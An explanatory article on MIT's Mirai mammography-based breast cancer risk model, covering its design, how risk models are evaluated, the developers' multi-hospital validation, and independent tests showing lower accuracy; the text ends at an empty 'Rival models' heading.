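# Mirai, MIT's breast cancer risk model, and its validation across hospitals

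## Breast cancer risk models before Mirai, and the 2019 MIT model

Mirai is a deep learning model that estimates, from one ordinary screening mammogram, a woman's risk of a breast cancer diagnosis in each of the next five years. It comes from the Jameel Clinic, the centre for artificial intelligence and health at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Regina Barzilay, a professor at MIT, and Adam Yala, then a doctoral student there, developed it with Constance Lehman, then chief of breast imaging at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and other colleagues. The three had published a simpler model in 2019. Most of Mirai's design addresses shortcomings in that model or in older statistical methods of estimating risk.

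### Why screening programmes estimate risk

Screening by age alone gives the same schedule to women whose risk of cancer differs several-fold. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* (Jones, Islam and colleagues, 2022) also reports that readers miss one in eight cancers on mammograms and that fewer than 30% of biopsies turn out malignant. With a risk estimate for each woman, a programme can decide who should start screening early, who should be screened more often, and who should also have magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which finds tumours that X-rays miss but is too expensive to offer to everyone.

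The American College of Radiology already bases its breast screening guidelines on risk. According to Healio's *Medical organization recommends breast cancer risk assessment for all women* (2023), the College recommends that every woman have a risk assessment by age 25. It advises women at average risk to start annual screening at 40, and women with a calculated lifetime risk of 20% or more, a known genetic risk, or chest radiation in their youth to start MRI between 25 and 30.

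There is now some trial evidence that using a computed risk score to select women for MRI benefits them. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which used an AI tool other than Mirai to identify high-risk women among those with negative mammograms. The women who then had an MRI had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower.

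### Mammograms and breast density

A screening examination normally consists of four X-ray images, with each breast imaged from above and at an angle from the side. Fat looks dark on these images, while glandular and fibrous tissue looks white. Breast density is the share of the breast that this white tissue takes up. Tumours also look white, so dense tissue can hide them. Density also raises the risk of developing cancer. *Long-term Accuracy of Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues, 2018) found that, among 132,139 women at screening in Washington State, the cancer rate was about four times as high in the densest category as in the fattiest, after adjusting for age and body mass index.

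Radiologists usually record density in four categories, which is crude because 78% of the Washington women fell into the middle two. Readers don't agree closely when they use a finer scale, either. In a 2015 Manchester study by Brentnall, Harkness and colleagues, *Mammographic density adds accuracy to both the Tyrer-Cuzick and Gail*, two readers estimated the percentage of dense tissue for each woman, and their estimates differed by almost 18 percentage points or more in a quarter of comparisons.

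### The Tyrer-Cuzick model

The MIT group used the Tyrer-Cuzick model, also called IBIS after the prevention trial that first used it, as its clinical benchmark. *Risk models for breast cancer and their validation* (Brentnall and Cuzick, 2019) describes how the model works. The model uses a woman's family history of breast and ovarian cancer and any gene test results; her age, height and weight; her ages at first period, first birth and menopause; her use of hormone therapy; and any earlier benign breast disease. Version 8 adds breast density, and the model can also use a score built from many common gene variants.

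The calculation has two parts. The first works on the family tree. From the relatives who had cancer, and their ages at diagnosis, the program computes the probability that the woman carries a harmful mutation in *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*, or a hypothetical third gene that stands in for all the inherited risk nobody has yet traced. These probabilities give her a genetic hazard, meaning the rate at which women with her family history develop breast cancer at each age. The second part multiplies that hazard by a factor for everything else:

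$$h(t) = h_G(t) \times r$$

Here $h_G(t)$ is the genetic hazard at age $t$, and $r$ is her relative risk from the remaining factors, scaled so that the average woman has $r = 1$. If she leaves a question blank, that factor counts as 1. The model uses the difference between her measured density and the density expected at her age and body mass index, so that it doesn't count age and weight twice.

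The program turns the hazard into a risk by adding it up over the years ahead, allowing at each age for the chance that the woman has already died of something else or been diagnosed with breast cancer. The total over ten years is her ten-year risk, and the total through old age is her lifetime risk.

The period over which risk is measured affects which women qualify for MRI. A 70-year-old has fewer years left to develop cancer, so her remaining lifetime risk is low even though her risk in the next few years is higher than a 45-year-old's. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, recommends MRI at a lifetime risk of 20–25% or more. DenseBreast-info's *New NCCN Guidelines Add 5-Year Risk to Breast Screening* estimates that about 20% of women in their forties pass the lifetime threshold, against about 1% in their early seventies. In March 2026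 the NCCN added that doctors may "consider" MRI at a five-year risk of 1.7%, a level that most women over about 58 exceed. Targeted Oncology (2026) reports that the same guidelines now accept a five-year risk computed by AI from the mammogram. Mirai produces this kind of risk estimate, but not a lifetime risk.

### How researchers measure a risk model

Suppose a model gives ten women five-year risks of 60, 50, 30, 20, 10, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 per cent. (Real risks are far lower, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) Over the next five years, only the women with risks of 60 and 30 per cent develop cancer.

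The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who develops cancer scored higher than a randomly chosen woman who does not. Pairing each of the two women with cancer with each of the eight without gives 16 pairs. The model ranks 15 of them correctly, and the exception is the pair in which the woman with cancer scored 30 per cent and the healthy woman scored 50. Its AUC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

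The C-index extends the AUC by also accounting for when cancers were diagnosed. If the woman at 30 per cent was diagnosed in the first year and the woman at 60 per cent in the fourth, those two also form a pair, and it is in the wrong order because the earlier cancer had the lower score. The model then has 15 of 17 pairs in the right order, which gives a C-index of 0.88.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off for high risk. At a cut-off of 40%, the model flags two women, one of whom develops cancer. Its sensitivity is the share of future cancers it flags, here one of two, or 50%. Its specificity is the share of healthy women it does not flag, here seven of eight, or 88%.

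Calibration is how closely the number of cancers a model predicts matches the number that occur. The ten risks add up to 200 per cent, so the model predicts two cancers, and two occur. Researchers report calibration as the ratio of observed to expected cancers (O/E), which is 1 here. The ratio is above 1 when a model predicts too few cancers and below 1 when it predicts too many.

Halving every score leaves the women in the same order, so the AUC and the C-index do not change. But the model now predicts one cancer instead of two, and it flags no one at the 40 per cent threshold. A good AUC is therefore not enough to justify applying a guideline's percentage threshold to a model's output.

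Risk models that rank women about equally well can still differ in how many cancers they predict. The review *Can the breast screening appointment be used to provide risk assessment* describes a comparison among 12,843 women in Marin County, California, 203 of whom developed breast cancer within five years. Tyrer-Cuzick had an AUC of 0.65, the Gail model (a short questionnaire) 0.62, and BRCAPRO (which uses family history) 0.60, so their ability to rank women by risk was similar. But Tyrer-Cuzick predicted 8% more cancers than occurred, the Gail model predicted 19% fewer, and BRCAPRO predicted 41% fewer, or about 120 instead of 203.

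### How accurate Tyrer-Cuzick is

In the Manchester study, which followed 50,628 women, Tyrer-Cuzick had an AUC of 0.57, which rose to 0.61 when Brentnall and colleagues combined it with density. Both AUCs are modest, and they are hard to compare with figures from other studies because 80% of the cancers were found at the entry screen. They therefore mostly measure how well the model identified women who already had a tumour, and only to a small extent how well it predicted who would get one. This matters a great deal for any model that reads images, because a mammogram, unlike a questionnaire, may show the tumour directly.

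The Washington study left out cancers from the first six months, so it is closer to a test of future risk. Brentnall and colleagues counted 2,699 invasive cancers, while Tyrer-Cuzick without density expected 2,645, an O/E of 1.02. But the model overestimated risk among women with a predicted ten-year risk of 8% or more, where the O/E was 0.79, and underestimated it among those under 2%, where the O/E was 1.22. Adding density did not correct these errors, but it raised the share of future cancers that fell in the high-risk group from 5.4% to 10.1%.

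Other questionnaire-based models do about as well. *Validation of Breast Cancer Risk Models* (McCarthy, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested four of them, not including Tyrer-Cuzick, on 122,556 women from three American health systems and found AUCs between 0.59 and 0.62.

The evidence on how well Tyrer-Cuzick works across racial groups is mixed. The model takes its baseline cancer rates from a registry in the Thames region of England and, unlike the Gail model, does not adjust for ethnicity. The largest test is *Performance of the IBIS/Tyrer-Cuzick model of breast cancer risk*, which followed 90,967 women from the Women's Health Initiative, a long-running American study, for a median of 19 years. The model ranked women's risk equally well in every racial group. It was well calibrated in most groups but overestimated risk for Hispanic women, with an O/E of 0.75.

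Doubts about the model's accuracy for Black women come largely from studies that compare risk scores without checking them against cancer outcomes. *Black Women Are Less Likely to Be Classified as High-Risk* examined the version 8 scores of 15,356 patients and found the pattern in its title. This is a concern because a woman who scores below the threshold may not get an MRI. But the lower scores are wrong only if Black women develop more cancers than the model predicts, which a comparison of scores alone cannot show.

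### The 2019 model

Density reduces a whole mammogram to one of four labels. Yala argued in RSNA's *Novel Artificial Intelligence Method Predicts Future Risk of Breast Cancer* that the image holds much more information, including subtle signs of future cancer that a network could learn for itself. Yala, Lehman and colleagues tested this in *A Deep Learning Mammography-based Model for Improved Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, published in *Radiology* in 2019, using 88,994 consecutive screening mammograms taken from 39,571 women between 2009 and 2012. A regional tumour registry supplied the cancer diagnoses. The group used 71,689 examinations for training, 8,554 for choosing between versions of the model, and 8,751, from 3,937 women, for the final test. All of a woman's examinations went into the same set, so the network could not score well in the test by recognising a breast it had seen in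 training.

The network was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network for image recognition. Its first layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. The sum is large where the image contains the filter's pattern, such as an edge. The next layer applies its own filters to that output and so responds to combinations of edges. Later layers respond to larger patterns, up to textures that cover large parts of the breast. Every few layers, the network adds the input of those layers back to their output, which makes a deep network easier to train. It then averages each of the last layer's pattern maps into a single number and combines those numbers into a probability of cancer within five years. Training adjusts the filters little by little so that women who went on to develop cancer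 score higher than those who did not.

The group built three models of its own and compared them with Tyrer-Cuzick version 8 on the same test women:

| Model | What it uses | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrer-Cuzick, version 8 | Questionnaire factors and density | 0.62 (0.57–0.66) |
| Logistic regression | Traditional risk factors | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) |
| Image-Only DL | Mammogram | 0.68 (0.64–0.73) |
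| Hybrid DL | Mammogram and traditional risk factors | 0.70 (0.66–0.75) |

The main result was the hybrid model's lead over Tyrer-Cuzick, 0.70 against 0.62 (P < 0.001). The logistic regression, an old and simple statistical method that used no images, also beat Tyrer-Cuzick, by 0.05. This is probably partly because the MIT group fitted its models to patients from the hospital where it tested them, while Tyrer-Cuzick was not fitted to that hospital's patients. The hybrid's lead over the regression was only 0.03, but still statistically significant (P = 0.01). The image-only model and the regression performed almost equally well, which is useful for clinics because a mammogram alone did as well as a set of risk factors that somebody has to collect.

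The results by race drew the most public attention. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Deep Learning Model Predicts Risk of Breast Cancer Better than Traditional Practice* gives the hybrid an AUC of 0.71 for both white and African American women, while Tyrer-Cuzick scored 0.62 for white women and 0.45 for African American women. It quotes Barzilay as saying that African American women had until then been at "a distinct disadvantage" in getting accurate risk assessments. However, the figures for Black women are based on only 11 cancers, and moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by about 0.09. An AUC of 0.45 is worse than chance, and the Women's Health Initiative study, with 6,783 cancers, found no similar result. The 2019 result was little more than a good reason to run a larger test on Black women.

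The group's next paper, *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2021), introduced Mirai and addressed practical gaps in the 2019 models. The 2019 models gave a single score for the whole five years, so a woman likely to have a tumour within a year could get the same score as one whose risk lay four years off. A clinic needs to tell these women apart when choosing between a scan now and a shorter screening interval. The hybrid, the best of the 2019 models, needed questionnaire answers that many hospitals collect only in part or not at all. Mammography machines also differ in how they render the same breast, and nothing in the 2019 training stopped the network from treating those differences as signs of risk. Every woman in the test had come from Massachusetts General, so nobody yet knew whether the scores would be as accurate at another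 hospital.

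## How Mirai works and what its developers found in 2021

Mirai takes the four images of one examination and estimates the woman's risk of a breast cancer diagnosis within one, two, three, four and five years. The data pass through four modules, which Yala and colleagues call the image encoder, the image aggregator, the risk factor predictor and the additive-hazard layer.

### From four images to one vector

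The encoder is a ResNet-18, the same type of network as in 2019. It applies the same filters to each of the four images separately and turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers representing the patterns it contains.

The aggregator is a transformer, a kind of network best known from language models. It receives the four vectors, each labeled with the breast and the angle. For each vector, it computes how much weight to give the others and mixes them in those proportions. It then produces a single vector for the whole examination. Mirai can therefore use relationships between images, such as a white patch in one breast that has no counterpart in the other.

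The third module uses this vector to predict the woman's answers to the Tyrer-Cuzick questionnaire. Massachusetts General had recorded the real answers, so the group could train the module to match them. If a hospital enters the real answers, Mirai uses them instead of its predictions. Hospitals without them can still run the model, which was not possible with the 2019 hybrid. Filling in missing answers with population averages would have ignored any information the image contains about the individual woman.

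### The additive-hazard layer

The last module turns the vector and the risk factors into five risks. Krasnova, Krylov and Sorokin (2026), in *Beyond AUC*, give a formula for it, which in slightly simpler notation is:

$$F_k = \sigma\big(b(x) + H_1(x) + \dots + H_k(x)\big), \qquad H_j(x) = \max(0,\ w_j \cdot x + c_j)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer, $F_k$ is the risk of a diagnosis within $k$ years, $b(x)$ is a baseline, and $H_j(x)$ is the amount that year $j$ adds. Training sets the weights $w_j$ and $c_j$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number $z$ into a probability that increases with $z$.

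The five-year sum is the two-year sum plus $H_3$, $H_4$ and $H_5$. The formula replaces any negative value of these terms with zero, so $F_5$ can never be lower than $F_2$. Suppose the baseline is −5 and the yearly additions are 0.4, 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0. The running totals are −4.6, −4.1, −4.1, −3.8 and −3.8, which give risks of 1.0, 1.6, 1.6, 2.2 and 2.2 per cent. Five separately trained models could give a woman a higher two-year risk than five-year risk. A single model can also learn from women with short follow-up. If a woman's records stop after two years, they can still be used to check her one-year and two-year risks.

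The zeros in the example are realistic. Krasnova and colleagues ran the published version of Mirai on 5,011 examinations from a Swedish dataset and found that the additions for years three and five were zero in every one. They attribute this to the rarity of cancer, which means that most training examples push all the risks down. Once an addition is zero for practically every woman, training no longer changes it. With nothing added for year three, the layer's three-year figure always equals its two-year figure.

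Mirai was built partly to tell near risks from distant ones, but it is much better at predicting who will get cancer than when. Krasnova and colleagues took pairs of breasts that developed cancer in different years, leaving out diagnoses in the same calendar year as the mammogram. Mirai's risk curves put the earlier cancer first in 57% of pairs (95% interval 51 to 62), compared with 50% expected from guessing. This weakness has little effect on the C-index, because at most 1.3% of the pairs it counted in their data compared one cancer with another.

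### Training Mirai to ignore the machine

If one mammography machine serves higher-risk women than another, a network may learn to recognise that machine's images and raise the score for everyone scanned on it. Yala and colleagues tried to prevent this with conditional adversarial training.

The method adds a second network, the discriminator, which uses Mirai's internal vector to predict which machine took the images. The two networks train against each other. According to *Seeing into the Future*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Yala, 2022), training aims to make the risk predictor as accurate as possible and the discriminator as inaccurate as possible. Whenever the discriminator detects a trace of the machine, training adjusts Mirai to remove it. In a conditional version, the discriminator also receives Mirai's prediction, so training targets traces of the machine that are unrelated to risk.

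The group could not get adversarial training to work on the whole model at once. It first trained the encoder on single images without a discriminator, then froze the encoder and trained the remaining modules against a discriminator. The discriminator took three training steps for each one of Mirai's.

To measure the effect, Yala and colleagues trained a separate classifier to guess the machine from Mirai's risk scores alone. The classifier had an AUC of 0.76 without adversarial training and 0.50, no better than chance, with it. But the test included only two machines, the Lorad Selenia and the Selenia Dimensions, both made by Hologic, and Mirai had trained on images from both. They pointed out that they had not tested Mirai on machines outside its training data. In a later study of Mexican women, *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, Mirai did worse on another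 maker's machine than on Hologic's, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

### The January 2021 tests

The group trained Mirai on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 women screened at Massachusetts General between 2009 and 2016. It held out 25,855 examinations of 7,005 other women for testing. A cancer diagnosis followed 588 of these examinations within five years.

| Method, at Massachusetts General | C-index | One-year AUC | Five-year AUC |
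|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrer-Cuzick, version 8 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Radiologists' assessments | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Image-Only DL | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Hybrid DL | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Mirai, images only | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Mirai, with questionnaire data | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.62 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). As in 2019, Mirai had the advantage of being tested at the hospital whose data it was trained on. Image-Only DL had the same advantage, because the group developed both models on that hospital's data. Since Image-Only DL is essentially Mirai's encoder trained on its own, the rest of Mirai's design accounts for a gain of about 0.03 in five-year AUC.

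Adding questionnaire data did not significantly improve Mirai's predictions (P = 0.27). The group also computed how strongly each input affected the score, averaged over all the women in the test. The average was 2.19 for the mammogram and 0.07 for *BRCA* status, the most influential questionnaire item. Harmful *BRCA* mutations are rare, so the low average does not mean that *BRCA* status is unimportant for a woman who carries one.

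The radiologists' row uses their BI-RADS assessments, the standard categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Radiologists did better than Mirai at one year (0.92 against 0.84) but worse from the second year on, probably because they look for tumours that are already there. Mirai also detects existing tumours to some extent. Of the 588 cancers, 147 were diagnosed within six months of the mammogram, and most of those were probably present when it was taken. When Yala and colleagues excluded these 147 cancers, Mirai's five-year AUC was still significantly higher than that of Tyrer-Cuzick (P < 0.001).

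The group then tested Mirai, without further training, at two hospitals that had supplied no training data. Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden provided 19,328 examinations, 1,413 of them followed by cancer. This was a case-control sample, drawn from all the women in the area with a breast cancer diagnosis and a random selection of those without, so cancer was much more common in it than in ordinary screening. Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan provided 13,356 examinations, one per woman, 244 of them followed by cancer. Mirai's C-index was 0.81 at Karolinska and 0.79 at Chang Gung, both higher than at the hospital that had supplied the training data.

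Most of that improvement is in the early years. At both hospitals abroad, the one-year AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.84 at Massachusetts General, while the five-year AUCs of 0.78 and 0.79 were only slightly above Massachusetts General's. Neither hospital had questionnaire data, so the developers could not run Tyrer-Cuzick there. They could compare Mirai only with Image-Only DL, which had C-indices of 0.75 and 0.70.

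### Choosing women for extra screening

A hospital that wants to offer MRI to high-risk women needs a risk cut-off. Yala and colleagues compared Mirai with the rule in American guidelines, a Tyrer-Cuzick lifetime risk above 20%. They used 9,284 examinations at Massachusetts General with no cancer diagnosis in the six months afterwards and a known outcome at five years. Of these examinations, 441 were followed by a cancer diagnosis. They set Mirai's cut-off at a five-year risk of 3.0% so that both methods would flag about the same share of women without cancer.

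Tyrer-Cuzick flagged about 101 of the 441, a sensitivity of 22.9%. Mirai, with questionnaire data, flagged about 183, a sensitivity of 41.5%. Their specificities were 85.4% and 85.6%, so each also flagged nearly 1,300 examinations that were not followed by cancer. MIT's announcement of the results, *Robust artificial intelligence tools to predict future cancer*, described this as "nearly two times more future cancer diagnoses", but the ratio is 1.8, or 81% more.

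The comparison puts Tyrer-Cuzick at a disadvantage because it tests a lifetime-risk rule against five-year outcomes. If the rule flags a 42-year-old who develops cancer at 65, she counts as a false positive. The rule also leaves most older women unflagged, even though their five-year risk is high. About half the cancers in the full test set followed examinations of women aged 60 or over. A fairer comparison would use Tyrer-Cuzick's five-year risk, with a cut-off that flags the same share of healthy women as Mirai does. Mirai would probably still do better, given its higher five-year AUC, but perhaps by less. The result does show that Mirai would do better than the rule clinics used at finding cancers in the next five years.

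The group also kept every woman who developed cancer but dropped healthy women with less than five years of follow-up, which raised the share of examinations followed by cancer from 1.7% to 4.8%. This need not change sensitivity or specificity, but it raises the proportion of examinations flagged by Mirai that precede a cancer. In this sample, that proportion was about one in eight. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about one in 21 if only 1.7% of examinations were followed by cancer. The proportion in a clinic should fall between the two, since some of the women with short follow-up will have developed cancer later.

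In the slides, Yala also compares the women on whom the two methods disagree. Among those whom only Mirai rated high-risk, 4.5% developed cancer within three years, against 2.6% of those whom only Tyrer-Cuzick rated high-risk. Yala presents this retrospective result as 1.7 times as many cancers for the same number of MRI scans. But 2.6% in three years is not a low risk, and a hospital that replaced Tyrer-Cuzick with Mirai would take MRI away from the women in that second group.

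The group tested Mirai abroad using the cut-off it had set in Boston, which was a five-year risk of 2.6% for Mirai without questionnaire data. At Massachusetts General, this cut-off gave a sensitivity of 39.7% and a specificity of 85.2%. At Karolinska, it gave 26.0% and 93.1%. Mirai flagged about 226 of the 869 future cancers there, and less than half the share of healthy women that it had flagged in Boston. At Chang Gung, sensitivity was 37.4% and specificity was 88.5%. Image-Only DL did far worse at Karolinska, where it flagged 0.6% of future cancers using its own Boston cut-off. Mirai still ranked Swedish women well by risk, but a hospital that adopts the Boston cut-off cannot assume that it will get Boston's results.

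### The seven-hospital study

*Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2022), published online in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* in November 2021, reported a larger test. It reused the three earlier test sets and added four from Novant and Emory in the southern United States, Maccabi-Assuta in Israel, and Barretos in Brazil. The counts below are from The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*, and the five-year AUCs are from Yala's slides.

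| Hospital | Examinations | Women | Followed by cancer | C-index (95% interval) | Five-year AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | 25,855 | 7,005 | 588 | 0.75 (0.72–0.78) | 0.76 |
| Novant | 14,157 | 5,887 | 235 | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) | 0.75 |
| Emory | 44,008 | 16,495 | 1,003 | 0.77 (0.75–0.79) | 0.76 |
| Maccabi-Assuta | 6,189 | 6,189 | 186 | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) | 0.75 |
| Karolinska | 19,328 | 7,353 | 1,413 | 0.81 (0.79–0.82) | 0.78 |
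| Chang Gung | 13,356 | 13,356 | 244 | 0.79 (0.76–0.83) | 0.79 |
| Barretos | 5,900 | 5,900 | 146 | 0.84 (0.81–0.88) | 0.82 |
| All seven | 128,793 | 62,185 | 3,815 | | |

It was unclear from the 2019 model whether scores would hold up outside Massachusetts General. Mirai's C-index, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was no lower at any of the six other hospitals than at Massachusetts General. That is unusual for a medical AI model, since such models often lose accuracy at new hospitals.

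Mirai's higher score in Brazil than in Boston is not evidence that it works better there. The scores include cancers diagnosed soon after the mammogram. Where women are screened less often, more of them will have a tumour large enough to see, and such cancers are easier to score correctly. The hospitals also differ in their patients' ages and in how they assembled their samples. The 0.62 for Tyrer-Cuzick that The ASCO Post sets beside these results comes from Massachusetts General alone.

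In a letter to the journal, a group of radiologists in Guangzhou objected that the study measured only how well Mirai ranked women by risk and reported no calibration (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Model (Mirai) Delivers Robust Generalization*). They also wanted cut-offs to suit local screening schedules, with higher sensitivity where women wait two years or more between screens, because a missed cancer then has longer to grow. Sensitivity instead fell when the Boston cut-off was used in Sweden, where screening is less frequent than in the United States.

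Jin and colleagues also asked how well Mirai works in extremely dense breasts. The January paper had reported similar accuracy across density categories at Massachusetts General, but that comparison included only 22 examinations of extremely dense breasts that were followed by cancer.

### Results by race

The developers' claims about race rest on similarly small numbers. In the January paper, Yala and colleagues gave these C-indices for Massachusetts General, with questionnaire data included:

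| Group | Followed by cancer | Mirai (95% interval) | Tyrer-Cuzick (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 512 | 0.75 (0.72–0.78) | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) |
| Asian American | 26 | 0.80 (0.68–0.95) | 0.54 (0.36–0.75) |
| African American | 21 | 0.71 (0.55–0.90) | 0.62 (0.44–0.84) |

Mirai's developers wrote that it "performed similarly across all groups", and MIT's announcement repeated the claim. The data are consistent with that, but also with large differences between groups. An interval from 0.55 to 0.90 runs from little better than chance to better than any breast cancer risk model yet built. For African American women, the intervals for Mirai and Tyrer-Cuzick overlap so much that the data do not establish which model ranks their risk better. The test found no difference between groups, but with 21 cancers it would have detected only a very large one. The developers acknowledged that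 their study included few African American and Hispanic women and called for larger tests.

The developers cited the result from Chang Gung as further support for Asian American women. That result has a far narrower interval and shows that Mirai can rank women in Taiwan well, but they are not the same population as Asian American women in Boston.

Emory's data allowed a much better comparison, with 1,003 examinations followed by cancer. According to The ASCO Post, Mirai's sensitivity there was 33.9% for Black women and 40.0% for white women, with specificities of 90.7% and 91.9%, and the developers again described the groups as similar. Taken at face value, these figures mean that among women who develop cancer, Mirai would flag six fewer Black women than white women per hundred. Among women who do not, it would flag a slightly higher share of Black women.

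The Post gives no confidence intervals. If the cancers were split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on the six-point gap would be about six points either way, so the true gap could be anything from zero to about 12 points. The range would be somewhat wider after allowing for women who contributed several examinations. To show that the groups are similar, the developers would have had to decide in advance how large a gap they would tolerate, then include enough cancers in each group to rule out a larger one.

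## Independent tests of Mirai, 2023 to 2026

Most groups outside MIT that have tested Mirai on their own patients report lower accuracy than its developers did. Much of the gap comes from whether the tests counted cancers that were already in the breast at the time of the mammogram.

Including cancers that are easy to rank raises a test's AUC. In an English study described below, Mirai had an AUC of 0.89 on mammograms that led to a cancer diagnosis, but 0.67 on the same women's mammograms from three years earlier. If a quarter of the cancers in a test were scored on the first kind of mammogram and the rest on the second, the AUC would be 0.25 × 0.89 + 0.75 × 0.67, or about 0.73. Without that quarter, the same model's AUC would be 0.67. A quarter is realistic, as the share in the developers' Boston test was close to that.

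The review *Current state of mammography-based artificial intelligence for future breast cancer risk prediction* (2026) found a gap of about this size across 41 retrospective studies. The median AUC was 0.75 when researchers counted cancers found at the mammogram itself and 0.68 when they excluded them. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* also reports a drop for Mirai. Its C-indices at the developers' seven hospitals ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 in the main analysis and from 0.69 to 0.78 when recent diagnoses were excluded.

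### Accuracy at other hospitals

The first large outside test counted only future cancers. Arasu, Habel, Achacoso and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model*, started from 324,009 women at Kaiser Permanente Northern California who had a negative screening mammogram in 2016. A mammogram also counted as negative if radiologists called the woman back and found nothing or only a benign growth. The group could not run its algorithms on everyone, so it ran them on a random 13,628 women and on every other woman in the cohort who developed cancer by August 2021, for a total of 4,584 cancers. It then weighted the results to represent the whole cohort. Hologic machines produced 87% of the images, and GE machines produced the rest.

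In the Kaiser test, Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC) model, which uses age, ethnicity, family history, past biopsies and breast density. Combining the two gave 0.68, a small but statistically significant gain over Mirai alone. Adding questionnaire data had not significantly improved Mirai in Boston, but that test had far fewer cancers. Mirai's AUC differed most from the Boston result at one year, when it was 0.68 instead of 0.84. The Kaiser test included only cancers that a radiologist had not detected, which excluded the ones easiest to find.

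Arasu and colleagues also tested four algorithms built to detect tumours. These algorithms had five-year AUCs between 0.63 and 0.65, slightly below Mirai's, but two of them had slightly higher AUCs than Mirai for the first year.

Omoleye, Woodard and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested Mirai on 6,435 mammograms from 2,096 women in a case-control study, *External Evaluation of a Mammography-based Deep Learning Model for Predicting Breast Cancer* (2023). Mirai's AUC was 0.71 at one year and 0.65 at five, which is low for a sample that seems to have included existing tumours. (Radiologists' BI-RADS assessments had a one-year AUC of 0.73, which would hardly be possible if all the mammograms had looked normal.) The AUCs were probably low because the sample included many women with benign breast disease or *BRCA* mutations. When the healthy women are also at high risk, they are harder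 to tell apart from those who develop cancer. Mirai's one-year AUC was 0.58 in dense breasts and 0.72 in the others, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.10).

The Mexican study followed 3,110 women who had screening at a private hospital between 2014 and 2016. It excluded mammograms that radiologists had rated highly suspicious, and only four of its 76 cancers appeared within a year, so it tested almost only how well Mirai predicts future cancer. Mirai's C-index was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). Women in the top tenth of scores were 2.7 times as likely to develop cancer as the rest.

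Britain invites women for screening only every three years, which leaves a long time for interval cancers to appear. In *Evaluation of a Mammography-based Deep Learning Model for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (2025), Rothwell, Rogers and colleagues tested whether Mirai could predict which women would develop one. They used negative mammograms from 134,217 women, 524 of whom later had an interval cancer. The fifth of women with the highest scores had 42.4% of those cancers, or about 222. Offering an extra scan to everyone in that group, nearly 27,000 women, would mean scanning about 121 women for each interval cancer that might be found early. HealthDay's *Risk Scores Generated by AI Algorithm Can ID Interval Breast Cancers* (2025) reports no evidence that accuracy differed between one-, two- and three-year predictions.

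*Mirai outperforms Tyrer-Cuzick in breast cancer prediction* (Allegretto, 2025) describes a preliminary comparison of the two models from Northwestern Medicine in Illinois. Georgia Spear and colleagues analysed 1,763 women with breast cancer and 56,953 controls. Among women who developed cancer after a negative mammogram, Mirai identified 23.6% and Tyrer-Cuzick 18%. This lead is much smaller than the one Mirai's developers reported, 41.5% against 22.9%. It is also hard to interpret, because Allegretto does not give the share of healthy women that each model flagged. A model that flags more women will catch more cancers even if it is no better at ranking women by risk.

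### Machines from other makers

Mirai was trained on Hologic images, and most outside tests have used them too. In the Mexican study, 685 women had their mammogram on a machine from the Italian maker IMS. Mirai's C-index for them was 0.55, compared with 0.63 on Hologic machines. Only 11 of these women developed cancer, and the confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.69, so the result can't show whether Mirai fails on IMS machines or works as well as it does elsewhere. Mirai's risk scores were also lower on the IMS machine, where the cutoff for the top tenth of women was 1.7% instead of 3.3%. The lower scores may be accurate, since 1.6% of the IMS women developed cancer, compared with 2.7% of the others.

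*Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test from Cambridge on other makers' machines. The group ran Mirai and three competitors, from iCAD, ScreenPoint Medical and Google, on 112,621 negative mammograms from one site with Philips machines and another with GE machines. Within five years, 1,225 of the women developed cancer. The four models' AUCs were 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65. Under an agreement with the companies, the group published all results under code names, so readers can't tell which AUC is Mirai's.

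The four algorithms, including Mirai, had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.71 on Philips images and between 0.68 and 0.72 on GE images. Mirai therefore works to some degree on both makers' machines. Three of the four algorithms performed about equally well on the two. At Northwestern, by contrast, Mirai's two-year AUC differed significantly between machine types.

Rothwell and colleagues also had to discard about one in eight mammograms because all the algorithms require exactly four standard images. Large breasts often need extra images, so in practice some women would get no score.

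### Rival models

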